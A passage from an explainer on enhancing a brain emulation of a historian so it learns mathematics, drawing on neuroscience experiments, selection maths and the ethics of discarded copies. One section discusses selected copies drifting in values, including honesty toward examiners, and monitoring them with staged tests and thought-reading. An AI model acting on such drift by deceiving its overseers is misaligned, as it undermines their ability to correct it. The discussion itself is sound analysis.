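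After $n$ experiences unrelated to the old skill, a fraction $(1-\eta)^n$ of the original strength remains. With $\eta = 0.001$, about 90 per cent remains after a hundred algebra exercises. With $\eta = 0.01$, only 37 per cent does. The copy with the higher setting learns algebra much faster, but if the same synapses helped it to structure a chapter, it may lose that ability.

Real brains have ways to limit the damage, and Zacharopoulos and colleagues describe one. They argue that good learning needs a plastic phase followed by a stable one, in which the brain protects what it has learned from later lessons. They took a rise in GABA in the frontal cortex as a sign of stability, and across their groups, people with a larger rise did better at the calculations. This is only a correlation, and GABA is an indirect measure of stability, but it suggests that a brain stuck in its most plastic state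 might learn even the new subject poorly.

The operator could imitate the two phases by raising the setting for a term and lowering it before the copy went back to its archives, much as the reopened periods in most of Nardou and colleagues' mice closed again within weeks. She could also have the copy write some history every day, so that both the old lessons and the new kept shaping the synapses it uses for writing. Both would probably help, but she would lose some of the speed that she raised the setting to get.

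She would also have to watch for changes that exams don't measure. A copy that learns mathematics more readily may also pick up other things more readily, including its tutor's opinions and tastes. The *Overview* considers altered values a greater risk with emulation than with the other methods it discusses, partly because the brain areas most involved in values may be especially hard to model accurately. If the copy passed the course but no longer cared about the seventeenth century, it would have gained an ability, but it would be harder to consider it the same person as the historian.

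Restoring a saved file would undo the damage, but it would also erase the mathematics the copy had learned. The most direct protection would be to hold fixed the synapses that the copy uses for history and let the rest change quickly, but that would require knowing which synapses those are.

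## Adding inputs, neurons or another person's skill

If the operator can't tell which synapses hold the historian's knowledge of history, the operator could leave them all alone and add something new. Strout (1994), in *Brain Enhancements*, suggested extra senses, more working memory, a built-in calculator and language modules for people whose brains run as software. He thought they might also swap memories, including skills such as driving. He assumed that somebody would understand the brain's circuits well by then. Experiments on real brains suggest that a few kinds of addition would require much less understanding.

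### A third pigment for adult monkeys

Male squirrel monkeys are red-green colour-blind. They have two types of cone, the eye cells that detect colour. S cones respond best to short wavelengths and M cones to medium ones. Most people also have L cones, which respond best to long wavelengths. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) injected a virus carrying the human gene for the L pigment under the retinas of two adult monkeys. An estimated 15 to 36 per cent of the M cones then made the L pigment as well as their own.

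For more than a year before the injections, the monkeys had earned juice by touching a patch of coloured dots among grey ones. They always failed to find the patch when it was a certain shade of blue-green or red-violet, however much they practised. About 20 weeks after the injections, when the new pigment should have reached useful levels, they began to find both. They could also tell the two shades apart, and the improvement lasted for more than two years. They still needed colours more than twice as strong as a female born with all three types of cone did.

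This meets the definition of expansion, since long practice had not given the monkeys the ability and the treatment did. Nobody had to design a way for their brains to use the new signal. Mancuso and colleagues suggest that it may have travelled through circuits that already compared blue with yellow. Suppose each of these circuits subtracts the M signal from the S signal, and that after the treatment some of them receive an equal mixture of M and L in place of M:

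| Light | S | M | L | Ordinary circuit, $S - M$ | Altered circuit, $S - (M+L)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reddish | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 | −2 |

Before the treatment, every circuit gives 0 for both lights, so the lights look the same. Afterwards, reddish light produces different outputs in the two kinds of circuit, and later stages of the visual system can use that difference. The monkeys' sight changed at about the time the pigment should have appeared, so Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the monkeys' brains did not rewire. But the study had only two animals and the pigment built up over weeks, so some quick learning could have gone unnoticed. The treatment has not yet reached people, and the review *Dyschromatopsia* reports that red-green colour blindness still has no effective treatment.

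An operator could do the same to an emulation by changing what some of its simulated cones respond to, and could also add sensitivity to ultraviolet. But the monkeys' problem was in the eye, and the rest of their visual system was ready to use the signal. Mancuso and colleagues contrast them with adults who grew up with a cataract in one eye, whose vision in that eye can no longer be restored. A new sense would help the historian with mathematics only if she already had circuits that could do mathematics but lacked the right input. It's hard to say what that input would be. A sense that showed her the shape of a function might help, but she can already get most of that help from a graph on paper.

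### An extra thumb

People can also learn to control a new body part. In *Robotic hand augmentation drives changes in neural hand representation*, Kieliba, Clode and colleagues had volunteers wear a robotic second thumb on the right hand for about three hours a day over five days. Pressing down with one big toe pulled the thumb across the palm, and pressing with the other pulled it up towards the fingers. The volunteers got better at every task they trained on, and they could touch the thumb to their fingertips blindfolded. Doing arithmetic at the same time didn't make them noticeably worse at building a tower with it. In *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device*, Clode, Dowdall and colleagues (2024) tried the thumb on 596 visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 96, and 98 per cent moved objects with it within the first minute.

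After five days, the extra thumb wasn't clearly worth having. A comparison group who wore a thumb that didn't move, and so had to use their own fingers, did better on most of the training tasks. Kieliba and colleagues also found that after training, moving different fingers of the hand that had worn the extra thumb produced slightly more similar patterns of brain activity than before, even when people weren't wearing it. The researchers don't know whether this change is harmful.

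The wearer also has to give up some use of the toes, and can't operate the thumb while walking. *Concurrent control of natural and robotic limbs through a tactile-encoded brain-computer interface* calls this augmentation by transfer. Augmentation by extension instead takes its control signal from activity that doesn't interfere with other movements. An operator could give an emulation as many simulated limbs as she liked, but she would have to find a control signal for each.

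For the historian, the nearest equivalent to the thumb is Strout's built-in calculator. Her copy could probably learn to send the calculator questions and read the answers, and would then integrate by parts faster than most mathematicians. But the copy would be using software, which the test for expansion rules out, and the calculator would not help it see why a proof works.

### Light sent to the auditory cortex

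In one-day-old ferrets, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT diverted nerve fibres from the eye to a relay station that normally passes sound to the auditory cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that the fibres from such relays have not yet reached the cortex when ferrets are born, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eye.

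*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) found that neurons in the auditory cortex had come to respond to edges at particular angles. Neurons that preferred the same angle sat together in patches, as they do in the visual cortex, although the arrangement was less orderly. These circuits formed on their own as the animals grew up with the new input.

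To test whether a ferret experiences light in its auditory cortex as a kind of sound, the laboratory rewired only one side of the brain. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how the ferrets learned to go one way for a light on the normal side and the other way for a sound. When a light then appeared that only the rewired side could detect, they went the way they had learned for lights. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex left them much worse at detecting such lights.

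Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but doubt that the auditory cortex had taken on a new function. They think sensory areas carry out similar basic operations on whatever input they receive, and that these operations are enough for noticing a light. The rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than normal. That requires more than noticing a light, but any sensory cortex may be able to do it.

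If cortex can learn to compute almost anything, a spare patch of it connected to the right inputs might let the historian learn mathematics. If Makin and Krakauer are right, the patch would already need to be capable of the necessary computation. They also point out that when an area starts doing something new, the rest of the brain has to be able to interpret its output.

Adult cortex can still acquire new inputs after losing its old ones. *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex* (Meredith and Allman, 2012) reports that, in ferrets that had lost much of their hearing when young, 72 per cent of the auditory cortex neurons tested responded to touch, compared with 1 per cent in hearing animals. Earlier work it cites also found responses to touch in ferrets deafened as adults. These results show that touch signals reach the auditory cortex,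 but not that the animals use them. *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas* notes that such new inputs can interfere with later attempts to restore hearing. The historian's cortex is already in use, so adding new tissue to her copy would be safer than repurposing the tissue she has.

### A device that imitates part of the hippocampus

Engineers have already built something that does part of the brain's own work. The hippocampus helps to form new memories, and signals within it pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. A memory prosthesis records neurons in CA3, calculates how CA1 should respond and stimulates CA1 to match. In simplified form, the model for one CA1 neuron is

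$$u(t) = \sum_j \sum_\tau k_j(\tau)\,x_j(t-\tau) + \sum_\tau h(\tau)\,y(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where $x_j(t-\tau)$ is 1 if CA3 neuron $j$ fired $\tau$ moments ago and 0 otherwise, $y$ records the CA1 neuron's own earlier spikes in the same way, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The neuron fires when $u$ passes a threshold. Researchers fit the numbers $k_j$ and $h$ to recordings. They don't have to know what any spike means.

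According to *Memory Prosthesis*, rats with damage to this pathway succeeded at a memory task less than half the time without the device and more than 90 per cent of the time with it. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson and colleagues, 2018) reports a later test of the method in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. According to USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), patients saw a simple image, waited while the screen was blank, and had to pick the image out of four or five. The researchers worked out a pattern of stimulation from trials that each patient had got right and played it back during later ones. Patients' performance rose by 37 per cent over baseline.

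*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that stimulation patterns taken from a patient's own successes work significantly better than random ones of equal strength, so stimulating the area is not enough to explain the effect. But in *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity*, stimulation weakened the activity people were using to hold an item in mind and made their working memory worse. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried fixed patterns intended to help patients remember particular kinds of image. Some patients remembered certain kinds better and others remembered them worse, though improvements were more common. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls the approach "still largely exploratory".

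The prosthesis is encouraging for copying a brain without understanding it, because a fitted model replaced a piece of working tissue well enough for rats to use. It is less promising as a way to give a brain new abilities, because the human version needs recordings of the patient succeeding, and the historian has never succeeded at real analysis. The device might still usefully deepen an ability she already has, by bringing her copy's memory closer to its best on every day of the course.

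### New cells and bigger brains

Biologists have also added living cells to brains, with the clearest results in animals that received the cells very early in life. In 2013, Han and colleagues injected newborn mice with human cells that grow into glia rather than neurons. The human glia spread through the mice's brains as they grew. As adults, the mice had synapses that strengthened more readily, and they learned faster in several memory tests. Mice given mouse glia showed no such gain. The human cells seem to have made the mice's own neurons more plastic, so this resembles changing a plasticity setting more than enlarging a brain.

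In 2024, Throesch and colleagues added rat stem cells to mouse embryos a few days old. Rat neurons grew throughout the animals' brains and connected with the mouse neurons. In some of the mice, the researchers had killed or silenced the animals' own smell-sensing neurons. The rat neurons in these mice carried smell signals well enough for them to find hidden food, though not as well as mouse neurons would have. So neurons from another species can join a developing circuit without anyone directing them, but here they only restored a sense that mice normally have.

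Neither experiment enlarged an adult mind. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers transplanting more than 100 million neurons into an adult human brain, increasing its total by about 0.1 per cent. The surgery would be dangerous, nobody can yet grow neurons of high enough quality, and the new tissue might not connect properly.

An operator could add neurons to an emulation without surgery. Each new neuron could receive signals from the old network and send its own back through a synapse whose strength starts at zero. The copy of the historian would then behave exactly as before until Hebb's rule strengthened these synapses. Perhaps a long course in mathematics would gradually bring the new neurons into use. In a young brain, chemical signals guide growing fibres towards suitable partners, but the builders of a forty-year-old's emulation might have left those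 signals out, since an adult hardly needs them. The operator would then have to choose the new neurons' partners herself. Even with good partners, the new neurons might merely take over work that the old ones already did well.

Growing a larger brain from infancy would avoid much of this trouble, because its parts could all develop together. A simulated child with twice as many cortical neurons might become a remarkable mathematician. But the child would be a new person with its own upbringing and memories, and the historian would still be unable to do real analysis.

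### More connections between distant areas

Benson-Tilsen reports that white matter, the long insulated fibres that link distant areas, makes up about half of the human brain, compared with about a tenth in rodents. He argues that since these fibres use so much energy, fast communication between areas must matter a great deal to thought. He proposes adding more of this communication by putting electrodes in several areas and wiring them together. He prefers this to connecting a brain to a computer because nobody knows how to write a program that would do something useful with a brain's internal signals, whereas neurons already organise themselves around signals from other neurons.

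By his estimate, an implant would need more than a million links to make a major difference to problem-solving, and current ones provide fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, and they don't carry the signals that a receiving neuron sends back across a real synapse. An emulation would avoid these problems, because a new link is just another entry in a list of synapses and can carry signals both ways.

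The operator would still have to decide what to link. Two areas with 100 million neurons each have $10^{16}$ possible pairs between them, so a million links would connect only one pair in ten billion. In the arithmetic training that Zacharopoulos and colleagues studied, people without stimulation were faster if their frontal and parietal regions were more strongly linked, which suggests trying those areas. But the finding doesn't indicate which neurons to link, so she would probably have to connect many at random, make the links weak, and hope that learning kept the useful ones.

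Extra links can also make a network unstable. Suppose activity $z$ goes round a loop between two areas and returns multiplied by $g$:

$$z(t+1) = g\,z(t).$$

If $g$, the factor by which activity is multiplied each round, is 0.95, a burst of activity falls below 1 per cent of its original size after a hundred rounds. If new connections raise $g$ to 1.05, the burst grows more than a hundredfold. Real brains have inhibitory neurons to prevent this growth, and their failure can cause a seizure. The operator would therefore have to add inhibition along with the connections. The connections would also need realistic delays, because the timing of spikes affects how synapses change.

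### Why a mathematician's circuits would not fit

Suppose a mathematician has also agreed to a scan. Copying his skill into the historian's emulation would be much quicker than waiting for extra neurons or connections to produce a similar skill.

The operator would first have to decide which neurons to copy, and the skill may have no clear boundary. Following a proof takes memory, language and attention as well as any abilities specific to mathematics. Even if she finds a circuit that seems central to the skill, in the mathematician's brain it receives signals from millions of neurons that have no exact counterparts in the historian's, so she would have to find other neurons there to connect it to.

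Even a good choice of attachment points would leave the two brains using different codes. Imagine that two neurons in each brain report whether a quantity is rising or falling. In the mathematician, "rising" makes the first neuron fire and "falling" makes the second. In the historian it happens to be the other way round. The copied circuit calculates

$$r = s_1 - s_2,$$

and treats a positive result as rising. When the historian sees a rising curve, her second neuron fires, $r$ is −1, and the circuit treats the curve as falling. It is working perfectly, on signals that mean something else. Its answers then go out in the mathematician's code to neurons that learned hers.

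So the circuit needs a translation at each end. If $x_H$ is the activity in the historian's brain that should feed the circuit, $C$ is what the circuit does, $A$ translates from her code to his and $B$ translates back, her brain should receive

$$y_H = B\,C(A\,x_H).$$

In the example, $A$ only has to swap two neurons. Real codes spread each idea over many neurons, each of which takes part in many ideas. Memory prostheses avoid most of this problem because they connect parts of the same brain. But *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* points out that they still have to turn one internal signal into another, whereas an artificial ear or a robotic arm connects at one end to the outside world, where engineers can see what the signal refers to.

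### Aligning two brains

Researchers can estimate something like $A$ by giving two people the same experience. They record $x_H(t)$ from one and $x_M(t)$ from the other, and look for the translation that makes the total mismatch

$$\sum_t \lVert A\,x_H(t) - x_M(t) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. In 2011, Haxby and colleagues did this with scans of people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, treating each person's patterns of activity as a rotated version of everybody else's. Once they had undone the rotations, they could tell which part of the film someone was watching from other people's scans, and did so much more accurately than when they matched the brains by anatomy alone. Safaie and colleagues (2023) aligned recordings of neurons from different monkeys that were making the same reaching movements. A program trained to read one monkey's movements could then read another's.

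Two emulations would be far better subjects. The operator could record every neuron while both emulations read the same thousand books, and might get an excellent translation of everything they both understand. But the historian needs the ideas she doesn't understand. Suppose she has never grasped the difference between two kinds of continuity, so her brain responds to both in the same way. Then $x_H$ is the same for both, and so is $A\,x_H$, however good $A$ is, so the circuit can't distinguish them. The operator could also copy the parts of the mathematician's brain that recognise such differences, but those parts need inputs of their own. If the operator keeps copying more, the result is a mathematician with some of the historian's memories.

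One experiment has moved something like a skill between animals. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes rats that had learned a task with long delays between seeing something and having to act on it. Researchers recorded the hippocampal activity that accompanied success in these rats and used it to stimulate other rats, which had never faced the delays. The stimulation improved the second group's performance. This is surprising because two brains can encode things very differently, but the signal only had to help with a simple choice, and the recipients already knew the basic task. They also received the signal anew on each trial, so the experiment doesn't show that they gained a skill they could use without it.

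### Learning from a borrowed circuit

The operator might not need a finished translation if the historian's copy could learn one. The rewired ferrets learned to use signals from the eye in a brain area that normally processes sound, and human adults learn to use an extra thumb. Sotala and Valpola estimate that a brain would need months or years to integrate with an artificial extension, but that would not seriously delay a copy running at 1,000 times human speed.

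What the copy had gained would be harder to determine. It might learn to pass problems to the mathematician's circuit and recognise the answers, much as it would with a colleague or a calculator. Benson-Tilsen is similarly unsure that linking two living people's brains would make either of them much better at hard problems, even though the link would be faster than speech and might carry thoughts they can't put into words. The operator could disconnect the circuit after a few subjective years and repeat the examination to find out whether the copy had learned the skill from the circuit or still depended on it.

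She could also use the mathematician without attaching any part of him. With a translation from his neural code to the historian's, the operator could work out roughly what activity in her copy would correspond to his when he understands a step. The operator could then reward the copy for getting closer to that activity, as experimenters did when they trained monkeys to produce new patterns. The translation would be least reliable for the ideas she lacks, and a brain like hers might need to understand the step differently. Still, any ability she gained would be her own, because she would learn it through changes in her own synapses.

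## Trying changes on copies and keeping what works

Farmers improved wheat and cattle for thousands of years without knowing about genes, by keeping seed from the best plants and breeding from the best animals. An operator with enough computing power could improve the historian's emulation in much the same way. She would make a thousand copies, alter each one a little at random, put them all through the mathematics course, keep the one that did best, and start the next round from it. If this worked, she would have a copy that could do university mathematics, but she would still have no structure-to-capability map.

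In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon grants that a brain looks a lot like spaghetti code. But she argues that people could get results the way evolution did, by trying variations, and could then copy any version that worked onto all the hardware they had. Shulman suggests altering the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these experiments to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive.

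Hanson doubts that there is so much to find. He thinks the complexity of the mind's design limits how far anyone can change it, though he allows that ems might expand or shrink particular brain regions. He expects a burst of exploration at first, after which the set of workable tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value. Moving a random wire in a complicated machine usually makes it run worse, and the same is probably true of brains. The disagreement is partly about how much harm the average change does, how much the effects vary, and how well the operator can tell which copy has improved.

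### The best of a thousand copies

Suppose a random tweak changes a copy's mathematical ability by −1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One unit here is the standard deviation among university students, so the average tweak takes a middling student down to about the bottom sixth of the class. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 23 copies in 1,000 end up better than they started. The best of the thousand typically lies 3.24 standard deviations above the average copy, so its ability changes by

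$$-1 + 3.24 \times 0.5 = 0.62.$$

That is a substantial gain from a process in which nearly every step did harm.

The operator can't see ability directly, though. She sees examination marks, and the top mark goes to a copy that is partly good and partly lucky. Let $\mu$ be the average change, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the changes, $z_N$ the typical position of the best of $N$ copies (3.24 for a thousand), and $\rho$ the correlation between the test and real ability. The copy with the top mark then has an expected real change of

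$$\mu + \rho\, z_N\, \sigma.$$

With a correlation of 0.6, this comes to −1 + 0.6 × 3.24 × 0.5, or −0.03. The whole gain has gone.

| Copies | Best copy's position ($z_N$) | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with a test that correlates 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.23 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.43 | 0.46 |

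Selecting from a thousand copies with a perfect test yields a larger gain than selecting from a million with the weaker one, so the operator would often do better to use her computing power for examinations than for more copies. If the weaker test's errors are purely random, giving every copy four examinations instead of one raises the correlation from 0.6 to about 0.83, and the gain from a thousand copies to about 0.35. Repetition doesn't help if the examination measures the wrong thing. For example, a copy that a tweak had made very good at memorising proofs would score highly on all four.

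Nobody knows the real values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for a human brain, and the bell curve is a guess too. The result depends entirely on the far upper end of the curve. If no small tweak can remove the historian's roadblock, the curve might stop at zero, and testing a million copies would then be no more useful than testing one. The gains also can't keep adding up at the same rate. Ten rounds at 0.62 each would put her more than six standard deviations above where she began, making her far better than almost any mathematician alive. The easy improvements would presumably run out long before that.

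Trial and error should work much better for making emulations more efficient. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a blog post on how quickly emulations might improve, quotes Hanson, who expects engineers to try many shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. He thinks they would easily make it several orders of magnitude more efficient before further savings became hard to find. A change of this kind passes if the copy still behaves like the original. For the mathematics course, the operator needs a copy that behaves differently from the original in one respect and the same in all others, which is much harder to check. But efficiency gains of that size would let the operator run many more copies.

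### Living with half a brain

Brains may be tougher than the example assumes. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, mostly in children. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, although they usually lose fine control of one hand and half their field of vision. If people can manage without half the cortex, a small random change seems unlikely to incapacitate them.

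The comparison with hemisphere removal has limits. The patients are usually young, so the remaining hemisphere has years to take over. The lost hemisphere was often working badly and disturbing the other one, so the operation can leave a child better off. It also leaves the good hemisphere's wiring intact, whereas a tweak might disturb every synapse on both sides. Healthy brains provide better evidence about small, scattered changes, because their synapses form and disappear all the time, yet people keep much the same abilities from day to day.

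Even if brains tolerate random changes very well, such changes might not be able to improve them. Imagine 101 neurons that vote on whether a line slopes up or down, each independently right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. With 50 of the neurons removed, it is still right about 93 per cent of the time. The circuit still works well after losing about half its neurons because many of them do the same job. For the same reason, no small change will make it much better at that job or make it do a different one.

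In the formula, toughness brings the average harm $\mu$ closer to zero, but it may also shrink the spread $\sigma$, which the search depends on. With an average harm of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05, the best of a thousand copies gains only 0.06 under a perfect test, a tenth of what the more fragile brain gained. If the spread stays at 0.5 instead, the gain is about 1.5. People who live with one hemisphere are evidence about average harm, but almost no evidence about how good the best change would be. The mice with extra NR2B and the volunteers who calculated faster under a weak current are more relevant, because in both cases a fairly simple change helped with something. But researchers chose those changes for a reason, and other people did worse with the same current.

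### A few dozen settings or a hundred trillion synapses

It matters a great deal what the operator varies. Write $w$ for the list of numbers she can alter, $\delta$ for a change to that list, and $A$ for the copy's ability. For small changes, a simple approximation is

$$A(w+\delta) \approx A(w) + g \cdot \delta - \tfrac{h}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ lists how much ability rises or falls as each number increases, and $h$ measures how much harm comes from disturbing the brain in any direction. Over many random changes, the middle term averages to zero, while the last term is always a loss. So the average random change does harm, even to a brain with plenty of room for improvement.

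The best possible change points in the direction of $g$, but when there are many settings, a random change is almost at right angles to it. With 25 settings, an operator who picks the best of a thousand random directions and the right step size gets a little over a third of the gain from a perfectly aimed change. With a hundred trillion synapses, she gets about one ten-trillionth of the gain from a perfectly aimed change, so even a huge number of rounds would make little progress.

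That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that every direction is equally dangerous, when many synapses may have no bearing on mathematics and little on anything else the test measures. If only a million synapses mattered, the fraction would rise to about a hundred-thousandth, which is still far too small for a process that sends a thousand copies to university in each round.

So a practical search would cover a few dozen general settings. These might include the learning rate in each of several brain areas, how long a receptor stays ready to strengthen its synapse, the strength of inhibition, and how rewarding it feels to solve a problem. Shulman's imitation drugs are changes of this kind, since a drug acts on one type of receptor wherever that type occurs.

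Searching over so few numbers also makes the failures useful. With 25 settings and a thousand marked examinations, the operator can estimate each setting's average effect and use the estimates to choose what to try next. She would also be building part of a structure-to-capability map. She can combine discoveries too. If one copy did well with slower forgetting and another with less inhibition, she can apply both settings to a fresh copy, which she can't do with what two copies have learned. The combination may turn out worse than either change alone, but she can find that out with one more test.

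Adjusting general settings might help if the historian learns too slowly or forgets too fast, but it can't supply the fractions she never learned, and it may not be able to produce some specific pattern of connections that her brain lacks. Evolution has also been adjusting the same settings for a very long time, though not to make people good at real analysis. Shulman expects some improvements to depend on quirks of the brain used in the experiments, and others to carry over to unrelated people. The more the improvements depend on such quirks, the further an emulation would pull ahead of others after a million experiments on it.

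### Following the slope

Instead of guessing directions, an operator could try to calculate $g$. The obvious way is to change one synapse, test the copy, restore the synapse and move on to the next. With a hundred trillion synapses and a test lasting one subjective second, this would take about 3,000 years on a machine that runs the copy at 1,000 times human speed. A million such machines would finish in just over a day, but one second is far too short to test mathematical ability, and the effect of a single synapse would be too small to measure.

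Engineers who train artificial neural networks have a much better method, called backpropagation. They run the network once, compare its output with the one they wanted, and work backwards through the calculation to find how each connection contributed to the error. One backward pass gives the slope for every connection at once and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

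To use this on an emulation, the operator would need a simulation whose output changes smoothly as its synapses change. Spikes make that difficult because a neuron fires only when it reaches a threshold, so a slight change to a synapse usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. People who train spiking networks get round this by treating the threshold as a gentle ramp when they calculate slopes. That often works in artificial networks, but the slopes are only approximate, and nobody has tried it on anything like a human brain.

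She would also need a record of what the brain did. Storing one number per neuron per millisecond would take about 300 quadrillion numbers for one subjective hour, though she could store occasional snapshots and recalculate the rest. Worse, the influence of an early event on a late one tends to fade to nothing or grow out of control over millions of steps, as the burst of activity can when it goes round a loop between two brain areas. She cares most about the result of an examination at the end of a course, months after the first lecture, and every slow rule in the brain will have been operating in between.

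She would probably settle for a more immediate score, such as how likely the copy is to write the correct next line of a proof. Then she would be training a skill into the copy directly, and the method would change whichever synapses most easily raised the score, including those that store the historian's knowledge of the seventeenth century. She could add a penalty for any change in how the copy answers questions about history. But the penalty would protect only what the questions cover, and she has no list of everything that makes the historian who she is.

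### Tests that take years

Checking whether a tweak has worked can take as long as learning mathematics. At 1,000 times human speed, a thousand copies studying in parallel would complete ten rounds of a four-year degree in about two weeks of outside time. In those two weeks, the copies would live through a combined 40,000 years.

Screening the copies could cut each round from 4,000 subjective years to about 220. The operator could talk to each copy for ten minutes, drop those that no longer made sense, give the rest a week of algebra, and send only the best fifty on to the full degree. But short tests are usually worse. A change that speeds up learning may also speed up forgetting, in which case the copy will do well in the first week but forget the material by the third year. A screening test that correlated only 0.6 with the final result could eliminate most of the copies the search was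 meant to find.

The operator also needs a single copy that is good at both mathematics and history. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson points out that the copy with the best average across several tasks may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task. An employer can avoid this problem by using a different specialist for each job. That doesn't help the historian, because she has no use for a mathematician who has forgotten how to write history, and the operator can't simply merge two specialists.

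### Selecting values by accident

Animals that people breed for one trait often change in others, and the same thing could happen to the copies. Suppose a 100-point scale measures how much a copy cares about the seventeenth century, and each tweak moves it up or down at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. Copies that care a little less about the past spend a little more time on algebra, so the score on this scale has a correlation of −0.2 with the marks. In each round the winner then cares less than its parent by an average of

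$$0.2 \times 3.24 \times 2 \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

Nobody would notice a change of that size in a conversation, but over twenty rounds it adds up to a 26-point change that the operator never chose.

More important values than a taste for archives, such as honesty with the examiner or concern for the other copies, could shift in the same way. Salamon warns that once people start editing brains, the results can quickly become inhuman. Shulman thinks operators could monitor copies with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. Copies could also agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had moved far, and replaced with fresh ones from a trusted file. That would work for routine jobs, but it can't protect a programme whose purpose is to replace the trusted file with something better.

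Hanson doubts that a mind's values sit in a separate part that one could check or hold fixed while everything else changed. If they are mixed up with the rest, finding and removing divergences could take a great deal of work. In a similar exchange on the 2016 mailing list, his opponent thought an em could protect its most important memories and attitudes and discard the clutter. Hanson called it wishful thinking to suppose that brains are so much easier to modify than ordinary software. If he is right, both the search and the safeguards would be harder, since tweaks that improve one thing and leave the rest alone would be rare.

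Slower rounds might help by giving each winner time to look over the changes and object to any it disliked. But the winner would be judging its new values by those same values. An unaltered copy of the historian, restored from the original file for each inspection, would be a more reliable judge because it can't drift along with the others.

Competition would discourage such patience. Shulman worries that if some alterations raised productivity but also raised the risk of insanity or changed values, rivals would have to adopt them or go out of business. This selection could happen without anyone intending it. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggested that fast, cheap copying might once again make the Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force in history. Salamon cites Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* for a world in which people engineer job skills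 separately from the parts of a mind that normally come with them. The historian's operator has only one customer and no rivals, so she could stop after two rounds.

### What the failed copies are owed

In the worked example, 977 of every thousand copies become worse at mathematics, and some of them may be confused, frightened or in pain. Whether that matters morally depends first on whether an emulation feels anything. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two views. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, so they think an emulation can't suffer. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a good enough emulation would be conscious too.

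Chalmers sides with the functionalists. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that behave identically, so that the person acts normally throughout. If consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish all at once when a single tiny part was replaced, or fade while the person noticed nothing and insisted that all was well. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness most probably remains. Critics can still object that behaving normally doesn't prove someone feels anything, and he admits that it is logically possible to do one without the other. His argument also concerns perfect duplicates, while the test copies are deliberately altered. Still, it would be strange if a small change to a learning rate abolished consciousness. Some changes might make experience worse, since the mice with better memories also reacted more strongly to inflammation.

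*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat emulated animals. As BioEdge reports it, we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly, so cruelty to a virtual mouse would be as wrong as cruelty to a real one. Applied to people, the principle would rule out most of the search, because no ethics committee would let a researcher alter the brains of a thousand healthy volunteers while expecting to harm 977 of them. The principle is deliberately cautious, and someone confident that software feels nothing would think it a mistake that holds back useful research. Someone less confident could still use it to limit the experiments, for example by making smaller changes and stopping a copy at the first sign of distress.

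Stopping a copy raises its own moral problem. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says death is usually bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the irreversible end of experience and identity, but that an emulation can undergo some of these without the others. An emulation destroyed and then restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup, which he calls a partial death. A test copy that fails after ten minutes loses ten minutes, while one that fails its finals loses four years, along with any friends it made among the other copies. The operator could store the copy instead of deleting it, but it's not obvious that a copy nobody ever runs again is better off than a deleted one.

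Hanson thinks copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. In his book, he expects ems to see a short-lived copy that ends as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. Every test copy of the historian would remember saying yes. But she might have agreed while thinking of the winner, and each of the thousand copies has only a one in a thousand chance of winning. An alteration might also change what a copy wants, or leave it unable to understand what it agreed to.

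Human volunteers can withdraw from an experiment, and it seems reasonable to give copies the same right. But then the copies that stay to the end would tend to be those least bothered by what happens to the others. Over many rounds, the operator would be selecting for that indifference as well as for ability. Saad (2025) argues that it would be extremely challenging to avoid both mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration and letting them become a threat. The operator faces a smaller version of this problem, because the surest ways to catch a dangerous change in values are to deceive copies in staged situations, read their thoughts and delete those that fail.

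### Whether the winner is still the historian

Suppose the search succeeds after twenty rounds, and the winning copy passes real analysis and writes a decent chapter on early life insurance. This counts as expansion only if the copy is still recognisably the historian.

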